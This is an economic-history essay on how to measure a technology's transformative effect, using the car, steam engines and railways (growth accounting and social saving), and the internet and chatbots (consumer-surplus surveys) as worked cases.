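The effect is large and the study is careful, but most of the period it covers falls after 1960, and it concerns highways in a country that already had cars. Its estimate can't be used to divide the move to the suburbs into a share caused by highways and a remainder caused by cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that highways without cars would have moved no families to the suburbs, cars on the old roads would have moved 5 in every 100, and the two together moved 20. Removing the highways would eliminate 15 of those moves, and removing the cars would eliminate all 20. The two effects add up to 35, more than the total, because the 15 moves that required both are counted twice.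 A claim about the car's effect therefore has to specify what else is assumed to stay in place.

The car's effect on both is hard to separate from that of public policy. Federal mortgage insurance, which began in 1934, favoured new detached houses, and from 1956 the federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of the interstates. The effect of cheap petrol is even harder to isolate, because nearly every American driver had it, which left no group without it for comparison. A defensible claim is that the car was necessary for the American pattern of suburbs and consolidated schools, and that public spending strongly affected how far the pattern went.

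### Road deaths, dependence and the limits of the benchmark

By 1960 the car scores well on all four measurements. It would score just as well if every change had made people miserable, because the practice benchmark doesn't measure whether changes were welcome. For example, none of the four measurements includes road deaths. According to federal figures, about 13,000 Americans died in motor accidents in 1921 and about 36,000 in 1960.

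Defenders of the car reply that people have forgotten how dangerous and filthy horses were. According to the Revs Institute's *Been There, Done That*, people in 1910 saw the automobile as the rescue from the horse's ill effects, and a motoring magazine had predicted in 1902 that it would relieve congestion. Access Magazine (2016) reports that the problem was growing because New York's density rose from about 39,000 people per square mile in 1800 to 90,000 in 1900, and each resident relied on horses more as incomes rose. It also reports that horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed about 200 people in the city in 1900.

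This is a good reply, and it reduces the car's net toll but doesn't cancel it. New York then had about 3.4 million people, so 200 deaths is roughly 6 per 100,000, compared with about 20 per 100,000 for motor vehicles nationally in 1960. Comparing one city with a whole country isn't ideal, but the gap is wide. Horses are also the wrong comparison for many city journeys. As the Chicago Public Library points out, horses in Chicago mostly pulled wagons and public vehicles, and residents got about on foot, by streetcar or by steam train. By 1960 the alternative to a car there would more plausibly have been an electric train than a horse.

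Defenders can also point out that driving became much safer, with deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles falling from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1960. Over the same years, deaths per 100,000 people rose from about 12 to about 20 because people drove so much further. If some of those extra miles were trips to a school or shop that used to be nearby, it is rather odd to count the lower risk per mile as a benefit.

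Ownership figures can't distinguish dependence on the car from enjoyment of it. Car registrations fell by only about 11 percent between 1929 and 1933, in the worst depression the country had known. People who like cars take this as proof of how much Americans valued them, and critics take it as proof that many could no longer manage without one. The figures are consistent with both views. It would help to know who kept their cars. If families within easy reach of shops, work and a streetcar kept theirs, that suggests they valued what the car added, but if those who kept them mostly had no other way to get to work, that suggests dependence. The practice benchmark doesn't measure consumer surplus, which is how much the car was worth to these families beyond what it cost.

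The benchmark can also understate change, because a "share of the relevant activity" requires an activity that existed beforehand. The Ohio woman's day trip to Cleveland replaced nothing, since she would not have gone by horse. Chicago had three horse-drawn or motor vehicles per 100 people in 1908 and 42 motor vehicles per 100 in 2000, an increase that replacing wagons with cars cannot explain. A study that measured only the fraction of old buggy trips now made by car would reach 100 percent and still miss most of what people did with cars.

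I think the defenders' best answer is to stop treating "transformative" as praise. The car changed everyday practice in the United States about as thoroughly as any machine has, and whether that was worth 36,000 deaths a year is a question for the outcome benchmark. The defenders can't use the extent of the change as evidence that it was good for everyone, because some of the people it affected most never drove. In 1915 the Department of Agriculture published a survey of the wives of more than two thousand of its crop correspondents. Women in Vermont, Mississippi and several states between complained that motorists had made it dangerous to take a horse and buggy out on country roads. A count of drivers would not include these women, although the car had already changed how they got to town.

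## Estimating the effect on output: the steam engine

Car registrations, journeys and closed village schools show how far the car changed American life, but not how much more Americans produced because of it. Output isn't the same as welfare, but it is what most people mean when they say an invention made a country rich. Economists have two well-developed methods for estimating how much of a country's output to credit to a single technology.

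The steam engine is a good case for learning how to estimate a technology's effect on output, because the estimates contradicted what most historians believed. In 1884 Arnold Toynbee wrote that the old system of making goods at home "was shattered by the power-loom and the steam engine". Bruland and Smith (2013), in *Assessing the role of steam power in the first industrial revolution*, trace a long line of histories in which the engine largely explains British industrial growth back to him. In a 1978 book, Nicholas von Tunzelmann found that the engine's effect was smaller and came later than many historians had supposed. Scholars still dispute this.

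### Growth accounting

Growth accounting divides output growth into contributions from capital, labour and total factor productivity. It starts from a production function, an equation that relates what an economy produces to what it uses:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, vehicles) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity, so if A doubles, the same machines and workers produce twice as much. The exponent α is between 0 and 1, and if capital grows by 1 percent and nothing else changes, output grows by about α percent.

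Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add. With ΔY/Y standing for the yearly growth rate of output, and the same notation for the rest:

ΔY/Y = α × ΔK/K + (1 − α) × ΔL/L + ΔA/A

Statisticians can measure the growth of output, capital and labour. They can't observe α, but competing firms should pay roughly what each machine or worker adds to their output. If they do, α is roughly the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. The only unknown is then ΔA/A, which is the growth of output minus the contributions of capital and labour.

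In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003) sets α at 0.4 for nineteenth-century Britain. Between 1831 and 1873 output grew by 2.4 percent a year. His figures imply that capital grew by 2.25 percent a year, which contributes 0.4 × 2.25, or 0.9 points. Labour grew by 1.25 percent a year, which contributes 0.6 × 1.25, or 0.75 points. The remaining 0.75 points are growth in total factor productivity.

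This remainder is a mixed bag. Better engines raise it, but so do better management and errors in the capital statistics. To isolate one technology, Crafts gives it terms of its own, as Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had done for computers:

contribution to growth in output per worker = s × k + w × a

Here s is the share of national income that goes to owners of the technology's equipment, and k is the growth rate of that equipment per worker. Economists call s times k capital deepening. The industry that supplies the technology produces output equal to a fraction w of GDP, and its total factor productivity grows at the rate a.

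For stationary steam engines, used in mills and mines, s averaged 2.2 percent between 1870 and 1910, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year. Capital deepening therefore contributed 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. The other product is harder to calculate because firms mostly made their own steam power, so there are no accounts for a steam-power industry. Crafts estimated it from the social saving.

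### Social saving and the American railroads

Social saving is the extra cost of producing the same output with the next-best method, usually given as a share of national income:

social saving = (P₀ − P₁) × Q₁

P₀ is the price of a unit by the next-best method, P₁ is its price by the new method, and Q₁ is the quantity people bought once they had the new method. In an example from Tim Leunig, another economic historian, a million people get something for $8 instead of $10, so the saving is $2 million. Strictly, P₀ and P₁ should be costs, since the gain consists of labour and materials that people can use elsewhere. Historians seldom have data on costs, so they use prices and assume that markets are competitive.

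Robert Fogel made the method famous in 1964 with *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. He estimated that moving the freight of 1890 by water and road instead of rail would have cost an extra 5 percent of GDP, approximately. If the economy grew at 3 percent a year, an America without railroads would have been as rich by 1892 as the real one was in 1890. Fogel concluded that no single innovation was vital to nineteenth-century growth, contrary to the prevailing view that the United States could not have grown as it did without railroads.

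He meant the figure to be too high. It assumes that farmers and merchants would have shipped just as much at the higher price, when they would really have shipped less and avoided part of the cost. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, gives Fogel's correction:

true saving ÷ simple saving = (φ^(1−η) − 1) ÷ ((1 − η) × (φ − 1))

The symbol φ is the price of the alternative divided by the price of rail, and η is the percentage by which traffic falls when the price rises by 1 percent. Crafts suggests that η was probably around 0.5, and that the simple method therefore overstates the saving by a factor of about two. But in his formula, an η of 0.5 gives a factor of two only if the alternative costs nine times as much as rail. If it costs twice as much, the method overstates the saving by about a fifth.

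Other critics thought Fogel's number was too low. Albert Fishlow, who made his own estimate for 1859, still argued in 2000 that the freight saving in 1890 was at least 10 percent of GDP. Fogel's figure also leaves out savings on passenger travel, which a later study estimated at another 2.6 percent.

Estimates for the same invention vary widely between countries. Railway freight saved 4.1 percent of national income in England and Wales in 1865, 26 percent in Argentina in 1913 and 31.5 percent in Mexico in 1910. Crafts explains that railways often saved rather little where barges and coastal ships already carried goods cheaply, and typically saved a lot where the alternative was a road. The estimates are therefore very sensitive to P₀, a price that nobody was actually paying for those goods. For example, one estimate for Spain in 1912 was 18.5 percent, but Alfonso Herranz-Loncán then found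 that road haulage had cost much less, relative to rail, than earlier scholars thought, and his own estimate was 7 percent.

Social saving corresponds to only part of what growth accounting measures. If wages and interest rates stay the same but a firm produces each unit at half the cost, it must be using half the inputs per unit, so a fall in cost is a rise in total factor productivity. Social saving captures this gain but leaves out capital deepening. Fogel reasoned that if Americans hadn't put their money into railroads, they would have put it into something else and earned about the same return. Growth accounting counts the railroad capital too. In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2002) suggests that many economists would expect the true figure to lie between the two, because a country can't redirect investment on that scale without accepting at least somewhat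 worse projects.

The methods also give different results when a country exports the new technology. In the late 1990s Ireland made about ten times as much information technology as it bought. Growth accounting attributes to it 3.82 percentage points of Irish growth a year between 1995 and 2000. The social saving for 1992–99 was 0.39 points a year, less than in the United States, because foreign customers got most of the benefit of falling prices. Britain likewise exported about half of its cotton output. Knick Harley calculated that the growth of cotton during the industrial revolution was worth about 11 percent of British income in 1841. He would have got 25 percent if he had not allowed for the falling price of exports.

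### Crafts's figures for steam

For steam, Crafts began with what it cost a Lancashire textile mill to run one horsepower for a year, including coal, labour, interest and depreciation. In the prices of 1900, the cost fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910. British steam engines had a capacity of 9.659 million horsepower by 1907, the nearest year with a count. The calculation is then short:

- Saving per horsepower: £7.9 − £4.0 = £3.9
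- Total saving: £3.9 × 9.659 million = £37.67 million
- As a share of GDP: 1.84 percent

Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. Adding the 0.09 points from capital deepening brings the total for stationary engines to 0.14 points a year.

Fogel compared railroads with barges and wagons, but Crafts used an older steam engine as the next-best method, comparing the engines of 1910 with those of 1870. His figure of 1.84 percent is Britain's gain from steam getting cheaper over those forty years. A comparison with waterwheels or horses would give a different number.

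He made similar estimates for railways, which ran entirely on steam at first. The published version of the paper, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004), adds steamships. All figures below are percentage points of yearly growth in output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Engines and railways | With steamships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 | 0.01 |
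| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The steam engine added almost nothing to measured growth in the sixty years after James Watt patented his improved version in 1769. Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year in 1800–30, as fast as in 1870–1910. But the owners of steam engines received only 0.4 percent of national income in the earlier period, compared with 2.2 percent in the later one. Because the growth rate is multiplied by this share, the contribution to growth was smaller in the earlier period.

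The early figures are based on little evidence. For 1800–30, Crafts first assumed that steam power had no productivity growth. In the published version he allowed for one known improvement, a saving of £84,300 a year on coal in Cornwall, where engineers were experimenting with high-pressure steam. The total still rounded to 0.02. A 2025 IMF article on AI still repeats his finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830.

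Crafts calls the contribution of the stationary engine "always quite modest". It was modest in any one year, but the yearly contributions accumulated. Compounding the column for engines and railways over the whole 150 years makes output per worker about 23 percent higher in 1910, or about 29 percent higher with steamships included. These totals are not in Crafts's papers, and they don't show how much poorer Britain would have been without steam, since investors would have put some of the capital to other uses. They do suggest that the cumulative effect was not negligible. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) later describes the effects of steam, electricity and information technology on productivity as big, though those of steam and electricity were slow to arrive.

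### Steam compared with information technology

Crafts compared steam with information technology, using Oliner and Sichel's estimates for computers, software and telecommunications equipment in the United States. Information technology contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1974–90, 0.87 in 1991–95 and 1.79 in 1996–2001. Steam's contribution never reached 0.68 points a year, the figure for the period that includes the 1980s, when people were complaining that computers had done nothing for productivity.

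The gap narrows if each contribution is compared with the growth of its own time. British output per worker grew by about 1.15 percent a year in 1831–73, so the 0.38 points from engines and railways in 1850–70 amount to roughly a third of it, though the periods don't quite match. American output per hour grew by 1.36 percent a year in 1974–90, and information technology accounted for half of that. Steam's share is still smaller, but it looks like a major source of growth in a slow-growing economy.

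One of Crafts's two caveats about the comparison concerns prices. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so if this year's machine costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, they record a large fall in price. Nobody has made equivalent adjustments for steam engines. Counting horsepower instead of engines partly accounts for quality, because a more powerful engine counts as more capital, but it misses improvements such as steadier motion. Using British computer statistics, which lacked the adjustment, Crafts estimated that it added a little less than 0.1 points a year to the capital part of the American figure and about the same to the productivity part. Without it, the 0.68 for 1974–90 would be about 0.5, which is still more than steam contributed in its best twenty years.

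The other caveat is about spillovers, the productivity gains that firms get from using a technology beyond what they pay for it. A factory owner who rearranges the building around a new source of power, for example, may gain far more than he pays for the power. Crafts's figures for steam and information technology leave out such gains. He argues that steam produced hardly any before 1850, because the major inventions in textiles were originally designed for other sources of power and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow. He thinks the spillovers may have been much larger after 1850. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, had valves that gave a smooth and continuous flow of power, which helped manufacturers concentrate production in larger works.

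Crafts's estimate for electricity shows how much this omission can matter. He credits electricity with 0.54 of the 2.15 percentage points by which American output per hour grew each year between 1899 and 1929. That includes an allowance of 0.24 points for spillovers in factories that replaced shafts and belts with wires. Electricity's contribution is well above steam's only if this allowance is included. Without it, the contribution is 0.30 points, less than that of steam engines and railways in 1850–70. Any ranking of the three technologies therefore depends heavily on spillovers, which Crafts estimated only for electricity.

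### The missing engines

Von Tunzelmann estimated a social saving for 1800 of the kind Fogel calculated. He found that replacing all of Britain's stationary steam engines with water and wind power would have cost 0.2 percent of national income. If Britain had kept the older engines and lacked only Watt's improved version, the loss would have been about 0.1 percent. He relied on a count of 1,330 engines built during the eighteenth century, which historians later raised to about 2,500. Doubling the 0.2 percent to reflect the higher count would still give less than half of one percent.

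Estimates for later dates depend on how much steam power was in use, and the count for those dates is much less reliable. The economic historian Sean Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, argues that scholars have missed a large part of it because they relied on the Factory Returns, reports by the inspectors who enforced the laws on women's and children's employment. Until 1860 these covered only textile mills. The 1870 Return covered many more trades, but it left out mines, flour mills and waterworks, along with many workshops that employed only men.

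It also has errors that are hard to explain. Inspectors recorded 15 metal foundries in the county of Suffolk, with 167 workers and engines of 47 horsepower, but in Ipswich, which is in Suffolk, they recorded four foundries with 1,523 workers and 234 horsepower. They listed 630 people in Suffolk's silk mills, but the population census a few months later found 1,708 silk workers.

Bottomley counted every stationary engine he could trace in Suffolk, using the production registers of two local engine makers, newspapers, tax records and trade directories. He found 305 engines with 5,186 horsepower in use in 1870. The official Return gives 1,792 horsepower. Less than half of this difference comes from flour mills, farms and other places outside the Return's scope. In the trades the Return covered, Bottomley found 3,643 horsepower, about twice the official figure.

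The horsepower figures are partly estimates. Engine makers usually quoted nominal horsepower, calculated from cylinder size. As steam pressures rose, this increasingly understated the power an engine delivered, known as indicated horsepower. In 1872 the fertiliser firm Packard had engines rated at 217 nominal horsepower that delivered over 600. Bottomley multiplied nominal figures by 1.5 for engines from before 1850, by 2.5 for those of the 1850s and by 3.5 for later ones. He reports that lower multipliers would reduce his Suffolk total only to 4,627 horsepower. A third of the engines had no recorded rating. He estimated some of these from the number of millstones or workers. For the rest, less than a fifth of all the engines, he assumed the most common rating, 8 horsepower.

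He then extended the result to the whole United Kingdom. For manufacturing, he assumed that inspectors had missed the same proportion of steam power everywhere as they had in Suffolk, which roughly doubles the national figure. He scaled up the Suffolk figures for milling and farming by population, and the figure for waterworks by urban population. Suffolk has no mines, so for mining he kept the estimates of John Kanefsky, whose count Crafts had used. His total capacity is 3.30 million horsepower, compared with Kanefsky's 2.07 million.

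This extrapolates a long way from one county. Suffolk's 1,792 horsepower was less than a fifth of one percent of the steam power in the national Return, and Yorkshire alone had over a hundred times as much. Bottomley reasonably replies that omissions elsewhere could have been worse, since Suffolk was one of only eight English counties whose inspectors claimed a complete return, and its inspector seems to have been unusually diligent. But much of the country's steam power was in the big cotton mills of the north, which inspectors had been visiting since the 1830s, and a cotton mill with hundreds of workers is harder to overlook than a Suffolk brewery. This objection isn't decisive, because inspectors missed most of the horsepower in Suffolk's silk mills, which were textile mills too. Bottomley's total could also be too low because it leaves out portable engines, which farmers hired for jobs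 such as threshing. Scaling from American data, he estimates very roughly that British farms had about 560,000 horsepower in use, counting portable and stationary engines together.

Neither Crafts nor Bottomley works out what the new count would do to the estimated effect on output, so the next calculation is only a rough combination of their figures. Crafts put the social saving from cheaper steam power in 1850–70 at 1.2 percent of GDP, on the basis of 1.67 million horsepower in use in 1870. Bottomley's figure for power in use is 2.44 million. If each horsepower saved the same amount, the result is:

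1.2 × 2.44 ÷ 1.67 = about 1.75 percent of GDP

Over twenty years, that adds 0.09 percentage points a year instead of 0.06. If capital deepening rose in the same proportion, the total for engines and railways would go from 0.38 to about 0.44. If inspectors elsewhere missed only half the proportion missed in Suffolk, the social saving would be about 1.4 percent.

Kanefsky's 1.67 million horsepower includes some waterpower, and Bottomley's 2.44 million seems to omit 39,000 horsepower in metal mines, but correcting these errors would change little. The assumption of a fixed saving per horsepower is more doubtful, because Crafts's costs come from Lancashire, where coal was cheap. Better engines mainly saved coal, so owners in places like Suffolk, where coal cost more, may have gained more from each horsepower.

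The new count therefore makes steam's contribution after 1850 noticeably larger, but of the same order of magnitude. It changes the estimates for the industrial revolution itself less. Bottomley could document only 16 engines in Suffolk as late as 1837, and he accepts that finding more steam power in 1850 and 1870 doesn't show that steam caused an industrial revolution usually dated to about 1760–1830.

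### Work that only steam could do

Bottomley's more fundamental objection is that some work had no next-best method. From 1875 four pumping stations lifted London's sewage, and the largest, at Abbey Mills, had engines totalling 1,168 horsepower. A waterwheel of above-average size produced 40 horsepower, so replacing Abbey Mills would have taken about thirty wheels, and replacing all four stations over sixty. The wheels would have had to stand along the main sewers and draw on the small rivers that run into the Thames, and Bottomley doubts that those rivers had even one site good enough for a 40-horsepower wheel.

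Smaller towns had the same problem. Bury St Edmunds, a Suffolk market town, wanted a water supply in 1858, but its advisers reported that the river didn't fall steeply enough to power the pumps. The next year the town bought a steam engine of about 8 horsepower. Horses might have managed that job, but not the 20 horsepower the town needed for sewage a few years later, since attempts elsewhere to make more than 16 horses raise water together had failed. In Ipswich, a steam mill that opened in 1846 could supply about 128 horsepower at any hour, more than the 116 horsepower that all 17 of the town's windmills in 1841 could supply together when the wind blew.

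Social saving can't be properly calculated in such cases because the formula needs P₀, the price of doing the job by another method, and no other method can do it. A historian who uses the cost of waterpower at good sites is pricing a service that nobody could have bought where it was needed. In an invented example, a town pays £1,000 a year for steam pumping and would pay up to £5,000 rather than go without it. Waterpower costs £1,500 a year in a hilly district thirty miles away, so the formula gives a saving of £500. But the town can't use the distant river, so without steam it would have no pumping and would lose £4,000 a year.

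The formula can even give a saving with the wrong sign. Railway passengers often paid more than the alternative would have cost, which makes P₀ − P₁ negative, as though trains had made them worse off. They paid more because trains were faster than any coach or barge. Crafts recognises this problem in his paper on social saving and points out that growth accounting has it too, because it also leaves out what a new service is worth to people beyond its price.

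The objection applies directly to von Tunzelmann's estimate, since he compared engines with water and wind. Crafts measures only how much cheaper steam became and how much more of it people used, at the price they paid. His figures don't assume that a waterwheel could have done work beyond its capacity, because an engine from 1850 could have pumped the same sewage as one from 1870 by burning more coal. But the objection still affects them, because they leave out the benefit of having steam at all for someone who had no alternative.

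Bottomley doesn't estimate the size of the missing benefit. Sewage pumps and other municipal engines supplied only about 2 percent of the steam power in use in Suffolk in 1870. Flour mills used far more, but millers could grind with wind or water, if less reliably. London needed over 2,500 horsepower of sewage pumps partly because it had become a city of millions, and steam had helped it to grow. In a Britain that never had steam, London would presumably have been smaller, and more people would have lived in small towns beside fast rivers. That Britain might well have been much poorer, but the cost of pumping the real London's sewage without steam would not measure its loss.

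National income also gives little weight to this kind of benefit. Statisticians usually value a public service at what it costs to provide, so GDP includes the spending on coal, wages and machinery for the pumps but does not directly count any lives they saved.

Von Tunzelmann later helped narrow the dispute. In *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800*, Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann argue that the small growth figures are compatible in principle with seeing steam as a breakthrough that gave Britain access to the energy in coal. This seems right, because wood, water, wind and muscle all limit how far an economy can expand, and removing a limit may bring little benefit until the economy reaches it. An estimate for 1800 can't include growth in 1880 that those limits would have prevented.

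### Why total growth is a poor detector

One could try to avoid these difficulties by looking at total growth, on the theory that a transformative technology should show up there. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* takes this approach. Steam engines, electricity, computers and the internet "radically changed the world", yet the trend growth of output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year. The essay concludes that we should expect a much larger effect from AI only if there is strong evidence for it.

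That is a sensible starting point for forecasting growth, though it describes what has happened and isn't a law. It would be a bad test of whether a technology was transformative, because every technology on the essay's own list, including steam, electricity and computing, would fail it, and so would an invention that did nothing.

One reason is that steam's contribution is small compared with the errors in the data. In 1981 Charles Feinstein estimated that British total factor productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year in 1801–30. Crafts's later figure for 1780–1831 is 0.3 percent. The periods differ, but most of the gap comes from better estimates of national income. The gap, about one percentage point, is more than twice the largest contribution Crafts found for steam in any period.

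Another reason is that an economy needs many things that don't substitute for each other. The Gradient gives the example of an economy that produces only essays and buildings. Suppose each takes half of all working time, people want the two in fixed proportions, and a machine makes writing 100 times faster. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 for building and half an hour for writing, so output only roughly doubles, even though writers' work has changed beyond recognition. If the machine took forty years to spread, the doubling would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth, and less if writing had been a smaller part of the economy to begin with.

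New technologies also arrive as the effects of older ones fade. British railways contributed 0.26 percentage points a year to growth in 1850–70 but only 0.07 in 1870–1910, while the contribution of steamships and stationary engines rose. A steady total growth rate can hide this kind of replacement, and it doesn't show whether growth would have continued without the new technology. Steady growth can also produce large changes over time. At 2 percent a year, output per person increases about sevenfold in a century.

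## Measuring gains in human welfare: the internet

A sevenfold rise in output per person doesn't make people seven times better off. Output is what a country produces, valued mostly at the prices buyers pay. Simon Kuznets, who helped develop the national accounts, warned in 1934 that they were a poor guide to a nation's welfare. Anyone applying the outcome benchmark therefore needs a more direct measure. Economists have worked hard to find one for the internet, because so much of what people do online is free.

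### What output leaves out

A household that swaps its CDs and printed encyclopaedia for free streaming and Wikipedia spends less and gets more, but only the lower spending shows up in GDP. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) puts the information sector's share of American GDP at about 4 to 5 percent in 2016, the same as 35 years earlier. By 2018 the average American was spending 22.5 hours a week online.

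GDP also leaves out unpaid time. Nordhaus (2009), in *Measuring Real Income with Leisure and Household Production*, thinks it plausible that time is the most important single input the accounts omit. If everyone learned to produce in four days what used to take five, and took the fifth day off, GDP would stay the same. As with London's sewage pumps, GDP includes what a hospital spends but not the extra years its patients live. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* points out that accidents and pollution can raise GDP because they lead to spending on repairs and cleaning.

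New goods and better quality should raise measured output, because statisticians use price indexes to separate inflation from real growth, and a better product at the same price is in effect a cheaper one. But the indexes can miss most of the improvement.

### The price of light

Light is a good test of a price index because people have always needed it, and a lumen from a candle is as much light as a lumen from a bulb. William Nordhaus calculated that in the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of comfortable reading light (about 1,000 lumens). By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second, a fall by a factor of more than 21,000.

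Part of the fall in the labour cost of light comes from higher wages, to which every kind of technology contributes. If wages double and lamps stay the same, light costs half as much labour. But the money price of light also fell much further than official figures suggest. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, compared a traditional price index for lighting with one that tracks the price of the light itself. He found that the traditional index had overstated price growth since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

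Suppose the price of an evening's candlelight stays at $10 for ten years. In year 10, someone starts selling a lamp that gives the same light for $1, and households switch. By year 20, the lamplight costs 80 cents, so the price of light has fallen by 92 percent. But a statistician who tracks candle prices up to year 10 and lamp prices after that records no change for ten years and then a fall of 20 percent. The index misses the drop from $10 to $1 when households switched, which was nearly all of the gain.

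Lighting is an extreme case. Bread hasn't improved a thousandfold, and people don't want 21,000 times as much light as their ancestors had, so the factor for lighting can't be applied to the cost of living as a whole. Statisticians have also become better at adjusting for quality, as they do for computers, but Feldstein (2017), in *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income and Productivity*, argues that American statistics still understate growth.

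In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, Diane Coyle (2026) argues that the sign of a transformative technology is a dramatic and continuing fall in price, which also shrinks its share of the economy. She puts electricity generation at only about 2 percent of British GDP and printing at about 0.5 percent. She calls both fundamental, because the present economy couldn't exist without them, but also unimportant, because they no longer drive growth.

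Coyle's argument is correct but limited. A household pays the same rate for electricity to run its refrigerator as to light its porch, and GDP counts both at that low rate, even though the household would pay far more to keep the refrigerator running. A small share of GDP is therefore not evidence that a technology is unimportant. But minor products such as felt-tipped pens also have a small share, so it isn't evidence of importance either.

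### Consumer surplus and time spent online

Consumer surplus is the value users get from a good beyond what they pay for it. If someone would pay up to $100 for shoes that cost $70, the surplus is $30. For a free service, the surplus is the full amount the user would be willing to pay.

Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow made an early estimate of the internet's welfare gains in 2006. Americans were then spending about 0.2 percent of their consumer budgets on internet access but around a tenth of their leisure time online, so what they gave up to use it was mainly time. Goolsbee and Klenow valued each hour at the user's wage and looked at whether better-paid people, whose hours are worth more by this measure, spent less of their leisure time online. The rate at which hours online fall as wages rise gives a demand curve.

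Suppose people who earn $20 an hour spend 10 hours a week online, people who earn $40 spend 5, and the line through those points reaches zero at $60. The surplus of someone who earns $20 is then the area of a triangle, ½ × 10 × ($60 − $20), or $200 a week. Goolsbee and Klenow estimated the surplus at about 2 percent of "full income", which counts the value of people's free time as well as their earnings. That came to several thousand dollars per user.

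The method needs only wages and hours, but it assumes that a person who goes offline could spend the time earning, which is seldom true late in the evening. Better-paid people may also prefer other hobbies. Time is also only a rough guide to value. *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, surveyed Facebook users in 13 countries and found that the third who used it most spent nearly 13 times as long on it as the third who used it least, but asked for only about twice as much money to give it up ($40.61 a month compared with $19.72).

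### Paying people to go without

A more direct method is to offer people money to stop using a service. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers recruited a representative sample of American Facebook users in the summer of 2016 and another in 2017. Each person made one choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a stated sum between $1 and $1,000. The share who refused at each sum gives the demand curve. To give people a reason to answer truthfully, the researchers picked one respondent in every 200 and carried out that person's choice, paying only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook.

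Half of Facebook's users would have given it up for a month in exchange for $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The margins of error are wide enough that the drop could be due to chance. In a European laboratory study, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, €97 for Facebook, €59 for phone maps, and €0 for Twitter.

Cheaper surveys, with almost 65,000 answers, covered a wider range of services. They asked about losing a whole category of service for a year, but nobody actually had to give anything up. The median valuations for 2017 were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for maps, $1,173 for video and $322 for social media.

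The figure for search engines is hard to believe, as *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says. Search, email and maps together come to nearly $30,000 a year, more than many Americans had to live on. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers suggest that many people need these services for their jobs. If so, some respondents' answers partly reflected their wages, which GDP already counts. The paid and unpaid results are also hard to reconcile. At $37.76 a month, Facebook alone comes to $453 a year, more than the $322 for all social media in the unpaid survey, though that survey covered internet users in general, not only Facebook users.

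The ranking of the services is probably more reliable than the amounts. When the researchers instead asked people to pick the best and worst options from lists of services and sums of money, the valuations correlated at 0.911 with those from the yes-or-no question.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, went further and observed what happened to people who stopped using Facebook. They recruited 2,743 American users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much each would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. Among the 61 percent who asked for less than $102, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and compared them with the rest.

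Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day. People watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. They also reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and continued to use Facebook less after the payments stopped. These people had asked for money to give up Facebook, which, by their own later reports, made them a little less happy.

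But questions about mood don't cover everything people want. Somebody might reasonably accept a slightly worse mood in exchange for knowing what is going on. The experiment also left out everyone who asked for more than $102, the people most likely to be getting something valuable from Facebook.

### From individual answers to a national total

The clearest published arithmetic is for chatbots, which people also use over the internet and mostly for nothing. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed American users in March 2026 and kept 1,908 responses. The survey asked whether they would give up all such tools for a month for one of seven sums, from $1 to $500. Nobody received the money. The calculation then goes as follows:

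1. Plot the share of people who would refuse each sum, and fit a smooth curve through the points.
2. Take the area under the curve up to $500. This is the average value per user, $124.50 a month.
3. Estimate the number of users. About 56 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, or 115.33 million people.
4. Multiply: $124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 months = $172.3 billion a year.

The median user would have given up the tools for only about $11.50. Using the median instead of the average in the last step gives about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the published total. The average is correct for calculating a total, since some users may value a service at hundreds of dollars a month, but it makes the result depend on a minority whose answers are the hardest to check. The result also depends on the $500 cap. Twelve percent of respondents refused even that amount, and raising the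 cap to $1,000 could add up to $60 to the average.

For this reason, totals from different studies may not be comparable. The 13-country study used medians. It surveyed 39,717 Facebook users in 2022, found a median value of $31 a month for Facebook, and multiplied each country's median by its number of users and by 12. That gives $246 billion a year, of which $137 billion is in the United States. The study then used a best-and-worst exercise to value nine other services relative to Facebook, including Google Search, YouTube, WhatsApp and Amazon. The total for all ten was $2.52 trillion, about 6 percent of the 13 countries' GDP.

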